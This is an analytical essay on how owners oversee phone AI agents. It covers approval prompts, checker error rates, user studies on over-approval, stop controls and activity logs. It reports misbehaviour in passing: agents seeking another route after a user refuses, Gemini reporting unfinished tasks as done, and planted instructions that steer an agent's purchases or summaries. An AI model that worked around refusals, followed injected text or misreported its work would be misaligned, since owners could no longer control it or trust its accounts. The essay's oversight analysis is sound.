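Suppose the weekly order takes ten minutes by hand, the spoken request takes 15 seconds and checking a prepared basket takes a minute. An agent that continues freely saves the owner 9.75 minutes. One that prepares the basket and waits saves 8.75 minutes, or about 90% as much.

The remaining risk depends on the software and on the owner. Let p be the chance that the agent picks the wrong address, m the chance that the software fails to hold the order, and d the chance that the owner notices the mistake at checkout. The chance that the groceries go to the wrong house is then

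$$r = p\,[\,m + (1-m)(1-d)\,]$$

Suppose the agent picks the wrong address in 20 orders out of 1,000, and the owner notices the mistake 80% of the time when asked to approve an order. An agent that continues freely sends all 20 to the wrong house. If the software always holds the order for approval, four go to the wrong house. If a checker decides which orders to hold, about 4.5 do with Gemini 3.8 Flash's 3.4% miss rate, and about seven with the small model's 20.3%. The miss rates come from other kinds of task and the remaining figures are guesses, so this is only an illustration. It suggests that, with a good checker, the owner would have approved most of the remaining mistakes.

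Needless interruptions reduce the benefit of letting the agent continue. If the 7.6% rate applied to groceries, the checker would wrongly stop about four of 52 weekly orders a year, and at 15.7% it would stop about eight. A needless stop at checkout makes no difference if the agent has to wait there anyway, but a stop after three items leaves the owner to fill most of the basket.

But an agent can still finish its task after being stopped. When Zhang and colleagues attached their small checking model to an agent on the 110 tasks of *GhostEI-Bench*, fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3 and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. The checker explained each block, and the agent could try another way. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that the checker interrupted midway still counted as partial.

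In the grocery example, the middle view preserves most of the saving in the owner's attention and prevents roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the wrong deliveries. That tradeoff is good if the food can come in the afternoon, but poor if the owner wanted it for breakfast, because the minutes saved don't account for the lost delivery slot. The view suits tasks that end in a single commitment that can wait, such as paying for a basket, much better than tasks in which the agent has to commit at once, such as the overnight spin-class booking.

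## Whether a watching owner would prevent the harm

Google's help page ranks monitoring above every other protection, yet Google built screen automation to run in the background. That design conflicts with the advice if monitoring means watching each tap, but not if it means responding carefully when Gemini asks for confirmation or clarification. Google does tell owners to review those requests closely.

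If a watching owner would catch nearly all of an agent's mistakes, letting it work while the phone is locked removes a lot of protection. But if the owner would miss most of them anyway, making the agent stop when the phone locks is inconvenient and adds little protection. Several experiments have measured how well people supervise agents, though none used a real phone agent. The results suggest that people are worse at it than Google's advice implies.

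### People watching an agent work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to Gemini's live view. Twenty-two people each completed eight web tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, on eight others. The websites contained dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a box already ticked to allow data sharing. When supervising, participants watched recordings of Operator and could pause the video, let it play to signal approval, or skip the task to object.

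The researchers say that supervision helped with 14 of the 16 designs, but their figures show better results for ten, the same for four and worse for two. The biggest gain was for bad default settings, which 33% of people avoided when working alone and 80% when supervising. For forced registration, the share fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so one person could change it by nine points.

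Tang and colleagues compared supervisors with people browsing alone, not with an unsupervised agent. Some of the gain may therefore come from Operator itself, which they chose because it had avoided more of these traps than the other agents they tested. The experiment shows that a supervised agent can do better than a person, but not how much worse the agent would do without supervision.

Many supervisors ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided traps they hadn't identified. But they focused narrowly on whatever the agent was doing. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. An owner watching an airport booking this way might well notice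 the wrong terminal but miss the cheaper car further down the list.

Attacks may be harder to notice than bad bookings, and an owner who sees nothing wrong has no reason to press "Stop task". In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), people's reported willingness to delegate tasks didn't change significantly after they watched agents face any of six kinds of privacy and security attack. The researchers suggest that participants may not have realised they were looking at attacks. The result is only indirect evidence of that, because someone could notice an attack and still want the convenience.

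Some people rarely step in even when they are free to. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with an agent, half of which they chose themselves. On the assigned tasks, people took an average of 1.6 actions and the agent took 7.1. On the tasks they chose, people took 0.9 and the agent took 6.1. One group, whom the researchers call "hands-off", rarely intervened, even though they had the agent in front of them and were taking part in a study about working with it. An unlocked phone in its owner's hand is therefore weak evidence that the owner is supervising the agent.

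Watching did help some participants, who hadn't thought to name a brand of toothpaste until they saw the agent choosing one. A question at checkout can also show the owner the brand, but by then the agent may have chosen other items to fit a brand the owner would have changed.

A better display can also help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found a computer agent's errors faster with a redesigned display of its steps.

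### People approving one action at a time

Many agents ask for approval instead of relying on the owner to watch. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

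Thirty-four of the participants had to allow or refuse every action, and they allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. Thirty allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, more than for any other action, and seven allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably sincere, since people may welcome a helpful call they didn't ask for, and no real money or messages were at stake. Those reasons don't explain as well why 12 people let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

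For another group, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and participants approved them 46% of the time. Better detection of risky actions, which the middle view depends on, is of limited use if the owner then approves them.

Yan let a third group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Given the options "allow", "ask" and "never", they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, the results suggest that owners who are invited to set limits may mostly postpone the decision.

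A much larger test produced a worse result. The AI company Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, Claude Code, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

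Anthropic was using these figures to justify making the automated check the default, so an independent replication would be more convincing. The testers also had none of their own work at risk. Tiredness can't be the main explanation, because they were already missing more than four-fifths of the commands before they had seen many prompts. An owner might do better with a prompt like "Deliver to your mother's house", which is easier to judge than a line of code.

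Real damage often involves approval prompts that gave the user too little information or that the user had switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports evidently involved both. A phone agent could repeat the second problem by asking its owner "Continue?" without mentioning the address.

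*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a long run of approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish rather than trust. It also describes agents that look for another way to complete a task after the user refuses a request. For example, if an owner refuses a $70 car because they no longer want to travel, the agent might book a $50 one instead. Refusing an action and stopping the task need to be separate choices, and the owner needs to know which one they have made.

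### What people do with coding agents

Usage records show how people behave outside an experiment, and the best ones come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with about 5% for new users.

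Anthropic takes this to mean that people stop checking every step as they gain experience, and step in when something needs redirecting. This is reasonable, but we can learn little about safety from most interruptions. About a third supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay.

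According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The gap doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, because a plan offers more to disagree with. But it is consistent with the idea that a phone owner would pay more attention to one request covering the shop, the total and the address than to a question about every tap.

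Anthropic also found that on complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. If phone agents behave similarly, much of an owner's control will come from the agent stopping to ask questions. This can work even when the phone is locked, provided the agent waits for a reply.

People can fail to check finished work closely enough. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the basic checks. Participants knew that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they failed to fix 43 of 71 hidden faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on the task when they fixed the fault, compared with 5.8 minutes when they didn't.

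An obvious failure made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task without faults came between the failure and the hidden fault. These samples are small, but if the pattern holds on phones, an owner who has just corrected the wrong terminal will check the next booking carefully and then go back to tapping "Confirm" without checking.

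Coding agents provide good evidence about people's habits, such as how they respond to repeated prompts, but poor evidence about how often those habits occur on phones. Programmers usually sit at a large screen, face dozens of prompts in a session, and can often restore earlier versions of their files. A phone owner may see only one or two requests per task, which should reduce fatigue, but can't undo a sent message.

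### How much an agent does before its owner stops it

Even an owner who notices a mistake needs time to respond. The number of actions the agent takes before it stops is roughly

$$N = r\,(t_n + t_r)$$

where r is the number of actions per second, t_n is the time the owner takes to notice, and t_r is the time they take to react. Suppose the agent acts once every five seconds, so r is 0.2. An owner who notices and reacts within ten seconds stops it after 0.2 × 10, or two actions. An owner who is away for 40 minutes, or 2,400 seconds, returns after 480.

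Five seconds per step is fast for current agents. The agent Guo and colleagues used took about 12 or 13 seconds, and the on-device agent in *MobileExplorer* took about 20. The last column of the table uses Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible.

| Time per action | Actions in 10 seconds | Actions in 40 minutes | Irreversible actions in 40 minutes, at 0.8% |
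|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2 | 480 | 3.8 |
| 12.5 seconds | 0.8 | 192 | 1.5 |
| 20 seconds | 0.5 | 120 | 1.0 |

Few phone errands would take 480 actions. At one action every five seconds, Johnson's nine-minute dinner order would take 108, leaving the agent idle for the other 31 minutes. The total is most relevant to an agent that is stuck or has a long list of errands.

The total is also a poor measure of harm. An agent could scroll through menus 479 times, using only battery, then pay for the wrong dinner with its 480th action. Another might message the owner's boss as its second action. The 0.8% average doesn't distinguish between these cases. It also comes from Claude's own classification of work that was largely software engineering. By comparison, over 4% of the actions in a 23-step grocery order with one payment are irreversible.

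The time between a mistake becoming visible and the agent committing the owner to it matters more. If the agent types the wrong terminal and taps "Confirm" 30 seconds later, an owner who is watching and takes ten seconds to react can stop it. An owner who looks up after a minute is too late, as is one who returns after 40 minutes. If the agent taps "Confirm" because it mistakes it for a button that displays the fare, the mistake commits the owner immediately, and even an owner who is watching closely can only cancel afterwards.

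Pausing before an irreversible action gives the owner as much time as they need to step in. If Gemini stops at "Confirm", as Google intends, it will take no irreversible actions during a 40-minute absence, however many times it taps.

The share of harm that a watching owner prevents is roughly d × s, where d is the chance that the owner notices a mistake and s is the chance that they then stop the agent in time. If owners notice 40% of mistakes, close to the rate at which participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed hidden faults, and half of those leave enough time to stop the agent, watching prevents 20 out of 100 harmful outcomes. If the agent pauses for the owner's review before every irreversible action, s rises to 1 and the same attention prevents 40, whether the owner reviews the action immediately or later.

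The estimate's inputs are guesses, and an owner looking at a wrong address may do better than a programmer looking for a hidden fault. But the estimate shows that an owner who leaves an agent able to pay on its own loses all the protection that watching gave. The owner loses much less if the agent always waits for them before paying, since they can still catch the error when they return.

### What still reaches an absent owner

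An indicator and a one-tap stop are largely useless when the owner is asleep or across town, because the owner isn't there to see the indicator or tap the stop. They can still help an owner who is in the next room or wearing a watch.

Gemini's notification probably appears on the lock screen. Google's help page calls it a "live update notification", and Google's developer guide, *Create live update notifications*, says that such notifications appear at the top of the lock screen and in a chip on the status bar. Android Authority reported that on Pixel phones they also appear on the always-on display, the dim screen that shows the time when the phone is idle. An owner walking past the phone could then see, without touching it, that the agent was working.

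Owners can dismiss an ordinary live update, and Google tells developers not to post it again if they do. Google says owners can't dismiss Gemini's chip, so it may be treating Gemini's notification as a special case. Other companies' agents might have to rely on ordinary live updates, which an owner could swipe away and forget.

The chip can't show much, since Android guarantees to display its text in full only if the text is under seven characters.

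A sound or vibration can reach an owner who isn't looking, even when the phone is locked. Google doesn't promise either for screen automation on its help page. 9to5Google reports that notifications let the owner jump in while Gemini works in the background, but an owner who has silenced the phone for the night would sleep through them. Android also sends live updates to some Wear OS watches, so the owner could still get an alert while the locked phone is in a bag. Google's notification guide doesn't make clear whether a "Stop task" button would also appear on the watch.

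An owner may also need to unlock the phone before using "Stop task" on the lock screen. According to Google's reference page for notification buttons, an app can require an unlock before a button works. If the app doesn't, Android determines whether one is needed. Google hasn't published which option Gemini uses.

The table sets out what is known about Gemini's screen automation.

| Signal or control | Does the phone need to be unlocked? | Main limit |
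|---|---|---|
| Notification on the lock screen | No, unless the owner has hidden its contents | The owner must be able to see the phone |
| Sound or vibration | No | Google doesn't promise one, and silent mode may block it |
| Alert on a watch | No | Only some Wear OS watches |
| "Stop task" in the notification | Not documented | The owner must reach the phone |
| Live view and "Take control" | Not documented | Would expose the app to a stranger if no unlock was needed |
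| Spoken command to stop | Not documented for app tasks | Gemini must hear the owner |
| Stop from another device | No such control documented | An owner who is far away may have no way to intervene |

A voice command such as "Hey Google, stop the order" would be very useful to an owner with wet hands, but Google's examples of what Gemini can do on a locked phone don't include it.

Suppose the owner is in the next room and hears an alert five seconds after the agent makes a mistake. They take 20 seconds to reach the phone, one to unlock it and one to tap "Stop task". If the agent acts once every five seconds, it takes about five actions in those 27 seconds. Removing the unlock step would save only one second. The alert makes a much bigger difference, because without it the owner might not look at the phone for 40 minutes.

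The alert would help most if it came before the irreversible action. If the chip looks the same from the first tap to the payment, the owner can't tell when to check the phone. A distinct sound 30 seconds before the agent pays would give an owner in the next room just enough time to stop it, though an agent that can predict the payment that well could wait for the owner's answer instead.

An owner who is away from the phone can't use either of the stop controls that Google documents for screen automation, because both are on the phone. Locking the phone remotely may not help, because an agent with an always-unlocked display can keep working. Google could probably add a remote stop without much difficulty. Google's servers already process what happens on the virtual display, according to 9to5Google, so Google could program them to stop choosing taps when the owner asks. A remote stop wouldn't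 undo an order that the agent had already placed.

There is a good case for letting anyone who can reach the phone stop a task without unlocking it. A stranger who pressed "Stop task" could leave the owner without a ride, or with a half-finished restaurant change, but couldn't redirect the car or spend money. Confirming an order should still need a PIN or fingerprint. Android and the iPhone both let an assistant's maker impose that requirement on individual notification buttons (Apple's developer reference calls the option *authenticationRequired*). On Android, though, the system may ask for an unlock even if the maker leaves the requirement off the stop button.

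## Whether an activity log can take the place of watching

An owner who was asleep or away while an agent worked can read its activity log afterwards. By then it is too late to stop what the agent did, but the owner can use the log to spot mistakes, support a refund request or complaint, and decide what to let the agent do next time.

Sometimes that is early enough. If an agent books the wrong hotel and the hotel allows free cancellation for 24 hours, an owner who reads the log at breakfast may lose nothing. The chance that a log prevents the harm is roughly

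$$P = d \times \min\left(1, \frac{W}{T}\right)$$

where W is how long the owner can still cancel, T is the time between their looks at the log, and d is the chance that they notice the mistake when they look. The formula assumes that the mistake is equally likely to happen at any time between two looks. The table uses an owner who looks once a day and notices 40% of mistakes, the same guess as for the watching owner.

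| Time left to cancel | Chance of looking in time | Harmful outcomes prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (hot food) | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 4 hours (a grocery delivery) | 17% | 7 |
| 24 hours (a hotel with free cancellation) | 100% | 40 |

An owner with the same attention would also prevent 40 by reviewing every irreversible action before the agent took it. Checking a log once a day can therefore replace watching when the owner has a day to cancel. It is almost useless for hot food orders, and it cannot stop a message that the recipient reads at once.

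### The history of app functions

The most detailed record in Android's published code covers AppFunctions, which agents call directly instead of tapping through an app. The owner can't watch these calls in a live view, so a record matters more for them than for taps. According to utzcoz, Android stores the following for each call:

- the agent and the app it called
- whether the call came from a user's request, a scheduled task or something else
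- an identifier that groups related calls
- a link back to the original interaction
- the time of the call and how long it took

Suppose a delivery app published separate functions for finding a restaurant, filling a basket and paying. An order would leave three log entries with the same agent, app and group. The owner could tell that the assistant had used the delivery app three times at about 2 a.m. in response to a request, but not which call paid for the food.

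Android's history has no field for the name of the function the agent requested or for the details the agent supplied, such as the address. The agent has to include both in its request, so Android has them when it creates the entry but doesn't keep them. Omitting them protects the owner's privacy, but they are what someone investigating a wrong delivery would most want to know.

The history doesn't have a field for the result either. MingWei (2025), in *Record AppFunction access after execution*, made Android add an entry once a call finishes, whether it succeeds or fails. A declined payment and a completed one could therefore look the same. The call also doesn't depend on the entry being saved. If one kind of error that the code anticipates prevents the save, Android only notes the problem in a technical log that few owners would see.

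MingWei's version kept entries for 30 days. By the time utzcoz read the code in March 2026, the limit was seven days. Because Android deletes old entries once every 24 hours, some could last nearly eight days. An owner who noticed an unfamiliar charge on a card statement two weeks after it was made would have found the entry under the old limit but not the new one.

Owners might also delete the evidence by accident. MingWei's code can remove every entry for a particular app, and utzcoz lists a component that monitors when an app's data is cleared. Android probably uses the two together. If so, an owner who responded to a bad order by clearing the agent's data could lose the record of what it had done.

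### What owners can open on their phones

Android's Privacy Dashboard is a settings page that shows what data apps have accessed. In May 2026, Google promised to add a history of which AI assistants were active and which apps they used in the last 24 hours. Android Authority's *Android will soon show what AI assistants are doing on your phone* called this "detailed activity logs for actions", but Google promised only the names of the assistants and apps. From such a history, the owner could learn that Gemini had used the delivery app, which they may well know already, but would learn nothing about the order.

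It is unclear whether this history has reached Pixel phones. 9to5Google's *Here’s everything new in Android 17 QPR1 Beta 2 [Gallery]* reported that Google had renamed a dashboard entry from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity", and described it as introduced in Android 17. But at the end of August, Android Authority wrote that the new dashboard wasn't out. Google may have added the menu entry to test versions before the history was ready.

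It is unclear whether the stable update in November included the assistant history. Mint mentions a log for some of Android's on-device intelligence features, but no assistant history. ENTER.CO's *Android 17 mejora la seguridad y estos son los Pixel compatibles* lists the features that Google highlighted on 1 December, and the history isn't among them either. Both accounts cover only a selection of features, so some Pixel owners may have the history anyway.

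The Agents page in the privacy settings did reach the stable release, but it seems only to list agents. It could remind an owner of an agent they had installed and forgotten, but its description doesn't suggest that it shows what an agent did overnight.

Samsung's *How to use AI assistant activity feature in Galaxy devices* (2026) describes an activity log in One UI 9, its version of Android. Owners choose an assistant, such as Google, to see timestamped entries from the last 24 hours or seven days, and can open an entry for details of the task.

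In Samsung's example, the owner asks Gemini to schedule an evening walk, and Gemini adds it to Samsung's Reminder app. Samsung also advertises the log as covering "cross-app automation", but the specific tasks it lists take place in its own apps. Samsung limits the log to "eligible" activities, so an order placed by tapping through another company's delivery app might not appear. The seven-day view matches how long Android keeps its app-function history, so Samsung may be drawing on that history and adding its own details.

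### What screen automation leaves behind

Android seems to keep less of a record of screen automation than of app functions. While an agent is operating apps through Computer Control, Android tracks which apps it is using and passes the list to the phone's home screen, which can mark those apps for the owner. utzcoz lists this tracking as the framework's audit feature but doesn't describe a stored history like the one for app functions, and Google doesn't mention one in its developers' guide.

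This is the wrong way round for the owner, because a function does one thing that the app's developer defined in advance, while an agent tapping through the same app could change the address, message the courier and order twice. The live view makes up for the difference only if the owner is there to open it.

Google may be building a broader record. Its developer reference page *AppInteractionContract* refers to a history of "app interactions" that other apps can read if they have permission. *AppInteractionManager* describes sessions in which an agent specifies which apps to use, much as it does for Computer Control. A single history could cover both the functions an agent calls and the taps it makes, but neither page says the history will include screen automation.

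For now, the best account of a screen automation task may be the owner's chat with Gemini. It contains the owner's request, any questions Gemini asked, the plan if there was one, and Gemini's final report. Google lets owners share these chats, so they evidently remain after the task ends. Google also keeps requests and replies in the owner's Gemini activity history, unless the owner has turned it off, but neither the chat nor the history provides a list of what Gemini tapped.

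The agent's screenshots would be better evidence, because one image of the checkout page could show the restaurant, the total and the address. But Google's help page for screen automation doesn't describe a way for owners to review screenshots from a finished task. Even if Google kept the screenshots on its servers, owners could use them as an activity log only if they could open them.

### Food sent to the wrong address at 2 a.m.

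Suppose the owner comes home late, asks an agent to order noodles, puts the phone down and falls asleep. The delivery app still has the owner's old address saved. At 2:00 the agent selects that address and pays, and at 2:40 the courier leaves the food outside a stranger's door. The owner wakes up at 8:00. Gemini is supposed to leave the final step to the owner, so this example assumes an agent that has permission to pay or one whose safeguards failed.

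The owner cannot use any of the records to cancel the order at 8:00, because the food arrived more than five hours earlier. Some records let the owner reconstruct more of the night than others.

| Record | App | Action | Address | Cause | Who requested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Dashboard history, as promised | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Agents page | Not documented | No | No | No | No |
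| App-function history | Yes | That a call took place, but not which function | No | No | A user, a schedule or something else |
| Samsung's assistant activity | Probably, for eligible tasks | Some details | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Gemini's chat and activity history | Probably | Gemini's own account | Only if someone mentioned it | Perhaps, if the request was unclear | The owner's request |
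| Screenshots, if the owner could open them | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if one shows the checkout | Perhaps | No |
| The delivery app's order history | Yes | The order | Yes | No | Only the account |

The delivery app's order history is the most useful record here, though nobody designed it for supervising agents. It would normally show the address, the items and the time. It probably can't show that an agent placed the order, since the agent used the owner's account. To find that out, the owner would have to match the order time against one of the records on the phone.

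Finding out why the agent used the wrong address takes more than a list of apps and times. The agent may have accepted the address the app had already selected, misread "home" in a list of saved places, or followed an instruction someone planted in a restaurant's description. An image of the address page might distinguish between these causes, and the chat would show whether the owner had named an address.

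The app-function history also gives limited information about who requested an action. It separates a user's request from a scheduled task, but a request recorded as the user's could have come from a teenager who borrowed the unlocked phone. A link to the original interaction may help by taking the owner back to the words of the request, but Google's *AppInteractionAttribution* allows the agent to leave that link empty.

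A refund is far from certain even with good records. The restaurant and the courier did what the order told them to do, and a log showing that the owner's agent chose the address would support them. The owner might have a better complaint against the agent's maker, especially if the agent was supposed to ask before paying. To prove that it didn't, the owner would need a record of whether anyone confirmed the order, and neither the app-function history nor Google's promised dashboard includes one. Google also states on its help page that the owner is responsible for unexpected purchases.

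The records are more useful for preventing a second mistake. Once the owner sees the old flat in the order history, they can delete that address from the delivery app, which would stop any agent from choosing it again. They could also set Gemini's screen automation to "Ask every time". Google's newer reference pages describe settings screens that show which apps an agent can use and which agents can use a particular app. The owner could use these to keep the agent out of the delivery app while still using it for everything else.

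### Who writes the record

A record is more trustworthy if the agent it describes didn't write it. Android itself writes the app-function history and checks the calling app's identity before a call goes through, so the owner can be fairly confident about which agent called which app, and when.

The stated reason for the call is weaker evidence. Google intends it to help privacy settings explain "why an interaction was invoked", but Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.ExecuteAppFunctionRequest* (2026), a list of changes between Android versions, shows that the reason is part of the request the agent sends. The agent apparently declares for itself whether a user asked for the call, and utzcoz doesn't describe any check on that declaration.

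Even an honest agent could keep a log that misleads the owner. Suppose the owner asks for noodles, and the agent adds a $40 bottle of wine because of a planted restaurant description. The agent would probably label every action as requested by the owner, since the owner did start the task. The log would then not show that someone else had influenced the order.

A more basic weakness of the agent's own summary is that it repeats the agent's errors. If the agent treats the owner's old flat as their home, it will report that it sent the noodles home, and the owner would find nothing wrong with that sentence even on a careful reading. They would notice the error only if the summary included the street address, copied from the order itself.

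Google warns that Gemini may report an unfinished task as done but doesn't say how often, so an owner can't know whether this happens once in ten tasks or once in a thousand. An attacker could also plant an instruction telling the agent to leave a step out of its summary.

Nothing in MingWei's code suggests that an agent can edit or delete its entries in the app-function history. The functions that delete entries belong to the system. An agent that works through an accessibility service might find another way, such as deleting a chat or clearing an app's data, because it can operate the physical screen much as the owner does. A Computer Control agent restricted to a delivery app would not be able to do this.

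Google also says that key parts of its AI security software are open source and that outside experts audit them. That can give people more confidence that the software handles data as Google claims, but owners can't use the code or the audits to check whether an agent sent an order to the right flat.

### Whether owners would read it and find the mistake

The best evidence on reading agents' records comes from computers rather than phones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* tested a redesigned display, and the results suggest that a log's layout matters, but the researchers had asked participants to look for errors. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers had to decide for themselves how much to check, and they left most of the hidden faults unfixed.

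A phone owner may have an easier job than those programmers, because recognising an old address takes no expertise. But the owner may also have much less information. A list that contains only "Gemini" and the name of a delivery app doesn't include the address, so even a careful reader couldn't tell that it was wrong.

The owner also has to open the log. On a Samsung phone, they go to Settings, then "Security and privacy", then "AI assistant activity", choose an assistant, and select an entry to see the details. Samsung doesn't say how many people do this, and Google's announcement of its dashboard history gives no estimate of how many people will check it. Probably few owners would check every morning after nights when nothing seemed wrong.

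Some mistakes are easy to notice. An owner who wakes up to find no noodles has a reason to investigate, and even a log that takes five taps to reach may be good enough. But if the agent sent a private message to the wrong colleague, or agreed to share the owner's data with a shop, the owner may not notice anything wrong for weeks. They would be least likely to open the log in these cases, even though they would need it most. By the time they had a reason to look, a seven-day history would have deleted the entry.

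More people would probably see a notice on the lock screen than a page in the settings. If it read "Ordered noodles, $18, to 14 Mill Lane", an owner could catch the mistake at a glance. The notice would also show the address to anyone who walked past, so the phone might have to hide part of it until the owner unlocked it. The agent could also ask before it paid, as in the middle view. That would have kept the noodles from going to the old flat if the owner had noticed the address.

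### The privacy cost of a detailed log

Any record that helps an owner reconstruct what an agent did can also help someone else learn about the owner. Even a bare list of apps and times could show that the agent used a dating app at midnight or a clinic's app every Tuesday. A partner who knows the PIN, or any app with permission to read the history, could read that list. If the log included screenshots, it would also show the messages and appointments.

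Google has already made this tradeoff for Private Compute Core, a protected part of Android that runs features such as Smart Reply. Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside* (2026) describes two levels of logging for data that leaves it. The limited level keeps some entries for up to three days. The detailed level keeps all of them for up to 12 hours, after a warning that the log may contain sensitive personal information. Both have a 100MB limit, and the owner can download the logs, delete them or turn logging off.

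These logs don't cover what agents do in apps, but if a record of the noodle order had similar limits, the owner would have to check it soon afterward. With the 12-hour limit, a record from 2 a.m. would still be there at 8 a.m. but gone by mid-afternoon. Screenshots could also exceed the size limit. If an agent saved a half-megabyte image for each of 108 actions, one dinner order would take up 54MB, and a second wouldn't fit.

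An owner who wants to complain could send the company a link to the Gemini chat as evidence, but Google warns that anyone with the link can open it. If the chat includes the owner's address, copying out the relevant lines would be safer.

Most of this exposure is avoidable, because an owner checking an order doesn't need a picture of every menu the agent scrolled through. One line per irreversible action would be enough, listing the app, the recipient or address, the amount, the time, and whether the owner or the agent confirmed it. For a delivery, that would add little to what the delivery app already stores. If the agent orders by calling a function, Android could take the address from the agent's request. With screen automation, the agent sends Android only taps and text, so the agent or the delivery app would have to supply the address, and the delivery app's version would be more trustworthy.
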